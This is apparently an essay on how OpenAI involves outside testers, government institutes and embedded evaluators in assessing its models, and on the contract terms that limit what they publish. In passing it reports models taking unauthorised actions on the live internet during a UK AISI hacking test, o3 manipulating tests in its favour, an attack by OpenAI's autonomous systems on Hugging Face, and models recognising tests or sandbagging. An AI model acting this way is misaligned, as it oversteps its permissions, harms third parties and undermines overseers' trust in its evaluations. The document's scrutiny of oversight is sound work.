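In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In ten of those runs, models took a total of nineteen unauthorised actions on the live internet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the rest. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it and have found no evidence of real-world harm.

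OpenAI (2026) published its own account on 4 August, along with an account of a separate incident at Irregular, a private testing company. It promised to review its approach to outside testing "in the coming weeks". The review would cover how OpenAI identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also cover monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test, and how testers report incidents. Incident reporting was an obvious topic to include, because UK AISI detected the activity on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. OpenAI did not promise to publish the outcome of the review, though much of it would explain the terms on which outsiders test its models, as Commitment VIII asks.

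The public learned an unusual amount about this test, though unfortunately it took an accident. Two organisations with different interests described the test, and their accounts agree on the number of actions by OpenAI's model, the dates and the test conditions. UK AISI also planned to have METR conduct an independent review. Neither the o1 evaluation nor the 2025 work on safeguards produced a matching pair of detailed accounts.

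Seven weeks later, UK AISI's early access came into doubt. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic had not given UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

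The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had then dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary, for which OpenAI again did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The public learned from officials and journalists that one government had tried to limit another's part in assessing OpenAI's models. The reports do not make clear whether OpenAI held a model back. OpenAI may have had good diplomatic reasons for staying out of a dispute between two governments that both test its products, but the question of how an external actor takes part was simple.

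### The case for confidentiality

Government testers have better reasons for secrecy than most. UK AISI may have withheld its biology findings on o1 because of the danger of misuse. Security flaws should stay secret until the company has fixed them. Test questions also lose their value once they are public, because they can end up in later models' training data. Partly for this reason, UK AISI wrote 32 of its 47 hacking tasks for o1 privately.

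All of this testing is also voluntary, and a company might offer less access if it expected every awkward finding to be made public. The frequent meetings and access to unfinished prototypes in 2025 probably depended on some privacy. Deep access with little publicity could well do more for safety than shallow access with a full report.

OpenAI's September 2025 update described the testers' access, how they worked and the kinds of fixes made, without explaining how to carry out an attack. Some facts may be sensitive for a while, such as the existence of an unannounced model, but that reason for secrecy ends when the model is released.

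OpenAI has since listed, in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, what reports on outside assessments increasingly need to include: the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. The 2024 o1 report does well by this standard. The list does not cover what the company did with the findings, which only OpenAI can disclose.

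## Private evaluators, academics and the public

OpenAI has disclosed more about its private testers, including some of what it did with their findings. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, posted on 19 November 2025, was OpenAI's fullest explanation up to then of how outsiders assess its models. It described three kinds of outside assessment and included excerpts from the contracts that testers sign.

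How far to trust an outside assessment depends largely on the assessor's access: what they can do with the model, what the company reveals about it, and how long they have. An assessor with too little access is likely to miss dangers. Access to the model ranges from "black-box" testing, where the assessor can only send requests and read the answers, to "white-box" testing, where they can also examine the model's internal calculations and retrain it.

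### Three kinds of assessment

In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation applies its own methods. Before GPT-5 launched, outside teams examined how long the model could work unaided, whether it deceived people or evaded oversight, how well it could plan laboratory work, and how well it could hack. One test was a virology exam from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

OpenAI gave these teams early checkpoints (versions saved before the final model) and some of its own test results. The teams working on hacking and biology tested GPT-5 with and without its protections, to learn what it could do if someone got past them. Several other teams could read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because signs of sandbagging might appear only there. This was much more than black-box access, though OpenAI did not mention letting anyone examine the model's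 internal calculations. OpenAI said the post explained how outside assessments "have shaped deployment decisions", but it gave no example of these teams' findings changing anything about GPT-5.

OpenAI was much more specific about gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. The main question was whether a malicious user could retrain it to reach the Preparedness Framework's High threshold in biology or hacking. OpenAI tried this itself and asked outside assessors to review its work, in what it calls a methodology review. Over several weeks, it gave them details of its method and records of the tests, and collected their recommendations. It then changed the retraining process in response, published a list of the recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others.

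This is the best explanation OpenAI has given of what it did with outsiders' advice. But the reviewers depended on evidence that OpenAI had produced, and they might have missed a problem that would have shown up only in an experiment that nobody ran. OpenAI said it did not ask them to repeat the work because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise, which is plausible for retraining on this scale.

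The third kind of assessment is probing by subject experts. OpenAI asked a panel to work through their own biological scenarios with versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that would answer any request, however harmful. The experts scored how useful the help would be to someone like themselves and to a novice, and noted where the model gave step-by-step assistance and where it only summarised. Their scores for novices were informed guesses, which are cheaper than a study of actual novices but less reliable. OpenAI wrote that this work was part of its overall assessment before both launches, but did not explain how much weight it gave the scores.

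OpenAI also didn't specify how long anyone had to test GPT-5, although a tester had already complained about having too little time with earlier models. In April 2025, METR reported that it had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than it had had for o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that the models could score higher if testers put more effort into drawing out their abilities. It also found that o3 had manipulated tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

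In a Future of Life Institute survey that July, *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) as private testers of o3, and wrote that assessors had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Access to the final candidates is valuable because a model can change late in development, but it doesn't make up for a short test.

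### What the contracts allow

Private assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. According to the excerpts that OpenAI published, a tester may use its results for non-commercial research and publication if it doesn't reveal confidential information without permission and submits the work to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before publishing.

OpenAI says that the agreements let it share sensitive material with testers, and that its review protects confidentiality and catches factual errors. The contract language gives it more power than those reasons require. The excerpts don't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing approval or set a deadline for its answer. Confidential information also includes the agreement's own terms, so a tester could not freely explain the restrictions it worked under.

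The contract treats results from a model as confidential if OpenAI has not released that model to the public by the proposed publication date, and the definition extends to individual "versions and snapshots". OpenAI will probably never release the early checkpoints, or the versions without protections, that it gives to testers. Read literally, the contract therefore lets it withhold results from those versions even after the finished model is on sale. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality duties two years after disclosure, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets.

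In practice, OpenAI has let testers publish. METR and Irregular released reports on GPT-5, and Apollo released one on o1, after OpenAI reviewed them. The public can't know whether OpenAI refused or delayed any other reports. SecureBio promises to say in its public reports if it had too little access to assess a model properly. If its contract with OpenAI resembles the published excerpts, it would need OpenAI's written approval to publish that statement.

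OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, either money or free use of its models, and some decline it. The company wrote that compensation never depends on the results. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but a tester that relies on the income still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

OpenAI deserves credit for printing the excerpts, because readers of a tester's report can now take the company's veto into account. This is the sort of thing Commitment VIII should allow.

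### Assessment before release

Private testers spent much of 2026 arguing that they were examining models too late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, September 2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. A model can do serious damage while only the developer's own staff are using it. Many risks depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which makes their behaviour less informative. Apollo's example was the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than the stage outside testers usually see.

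In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tried to assess whole companies. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved what non-public information it could disclose. In return for letting the companies veto disclosures, METR got information that ordinary pre-release testing would not have produced. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company has a model to release.

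On 22 September, OpenAI published its priorities and principles for assessors, as Constantin reported. Seven weeks earlier, the incidents at UK AISI and Irregular had led it to promise a review of outside testing. The document relies on the idea of a safety case, a structured argument that a company is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity, such as training a model or letting staff use it. A safety case consists of specific claims that can be tested against evidence, and it must also state its assumptions, uncertainties and the remaining risk.

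OpenAI wants assessors to examine whether the evidence supports a safety case and whether its staff followed the conditions in it. As a hypothetical example, the case for using a new model internally might assume that someone reviews every monitoring alert within an hour. An assessor could check the alerts to see whether they were reviewed in time.

This is the closest OpenAI has come to inviting outsiders to check its adherence since it dropped its 2023 audit promise. But Commitment VIII concerns adherence to the safety framework, and a safety case covers only one activity. OpenAI's staff could meet every condition in a safety case while its leadership skipped a step that the Preparedness Framework requires.

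OpenAI also asked for assessors to test its safeguards with "grey-box" access, meaning some knowledge of how the safeguards work. Under the principles, companies would get time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and could request redactions. A delay makes sense for a security flaw but is harder to justify for a finding that the company broke its own rules, because publishing it would not make the breach worse.

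### The embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, shortly after Anthropic made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations whose staff would work inside the company. The table draws on OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

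| Assessor | What it will examine | Announced access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six staff for four months; selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its researchers analyse models' internal workings with its own software |
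| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including what OpenAI's own tests missed | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and "reward hacking" (scoring well by cheating) | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal, with chains of thought; selected tests and safety case documents |

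Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. OpenAI and METR have tentatively agreed on a further assessment of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

In these areas the four groups will see far more than the GPT-5 testers did. Goodfire's work is the closest to white-box access but the least like an independent assessment, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought it looked much like contract work. None of the published aims is to check whether OpenAI followed the Preparedness Framework.

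Transluce published its terms in detail. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. If that is not enough, it can go to the committee directly.

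Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee, which can delay a release, will receive the full version, but the published terms don't require it to respond.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

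These terms are better for the public than the contracts of 2025. OpenAI can still keep much evidence out of the reports, but Apollo and Transluce can now tell readers that it has done so and whether it mattered. OpenAI also covered the rules on scope, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication in its own announcement. For this pilot, it has explained much of *how* outsiders take part.

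OpenAI may not have given outside assessors the part that Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that such interviews help an evaluator find what it has overlooked. She also pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

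OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak with employees who are not on the approved list. Some restrictions are reasonable, since a company can't sensibly open all its private messages to outsiders on their first day. But that is a reason to promise less than the "employee-like" access Altman had promised only two months earlier. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and the choice of assessors but judged that it did not meet the pledge. He noted that OpenAI had presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under a separate White House accord, without mentioning Altman's words.

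In early December the dispute turned to whether OpenAI was providing even the access it had announced. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had gone public during negotiations. Nightingale argued in a memo that the access offered was too limited to assess the claims in Apollo's remit. Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

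Chen did not specify in the reported reply what Apollo will be able to see. In November, OpenAI promised "selected public and unreleased models" for the first stage alone, which is hard to reconcile with access to one part of one model's training. If Meinke's description is accurate and nothing changes, Apollo could not answer one of its four questions, whether models have tried to undermine their developers' controls during internal use, because the evidence comes from what models do after training. The talks were continuing at the time of the reports, so OpenAI may yet widen the access.

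### Academics, civil society and the public

OpenAI has explained much less about the role of academics, civil society and the public, partly because the categories overlap. METR and Transluce are non-profits, so their work could count as civil society's part. Some of the experts who probed GPT-5 may have been academics, but OpenAI did not give their affiliations.

Research institutions and civil society groups can take part through the Red Teaming Network. OpenAI explained in a footnote to the November 2025 post that red teaming tests particular safeguards in detail and provides data for building new evaluations. Red-teamers can therefore influence release decisions indirectly, if results from tests built on their attacks reach the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI did not describe a case in which this happened.

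Safety researchers with early access to models help only if they find something and can report it. One of the contract excerpts appears to cover such work. It lets a researcher include results from a publicly available version of the model in non-commercial or academic work without OpenAI's approval, but requires written approval for results from any other version. An academic who found a danger during early access would therefore need OpenAI's permission to warn the public before the launch.

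The public takes part mainly through what OpenAI calls collective alignment, its projects for gathering people's views on how its models should behave. These projects are worthwhile, but they address a different question from those in Commitment VIII. Someone's opinion on how ChatGPT should discuss politics has little bearing on whether the model could help make a biological weapon or whether OpenAI's threshold for that danger is too high.

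OpenAI listed red teaming, collective alignment, its work with governments, and two advisory groups on mental health and well-being in a single paragraph near the end of the November post. It wrote that these efforts contribute "different forms of expertise", but did not explain how their input informs decisions about severe risks. The most visible civil society scrutiny of OpenAI in late 2026 came from Nightingale, which has no role in the pilot.
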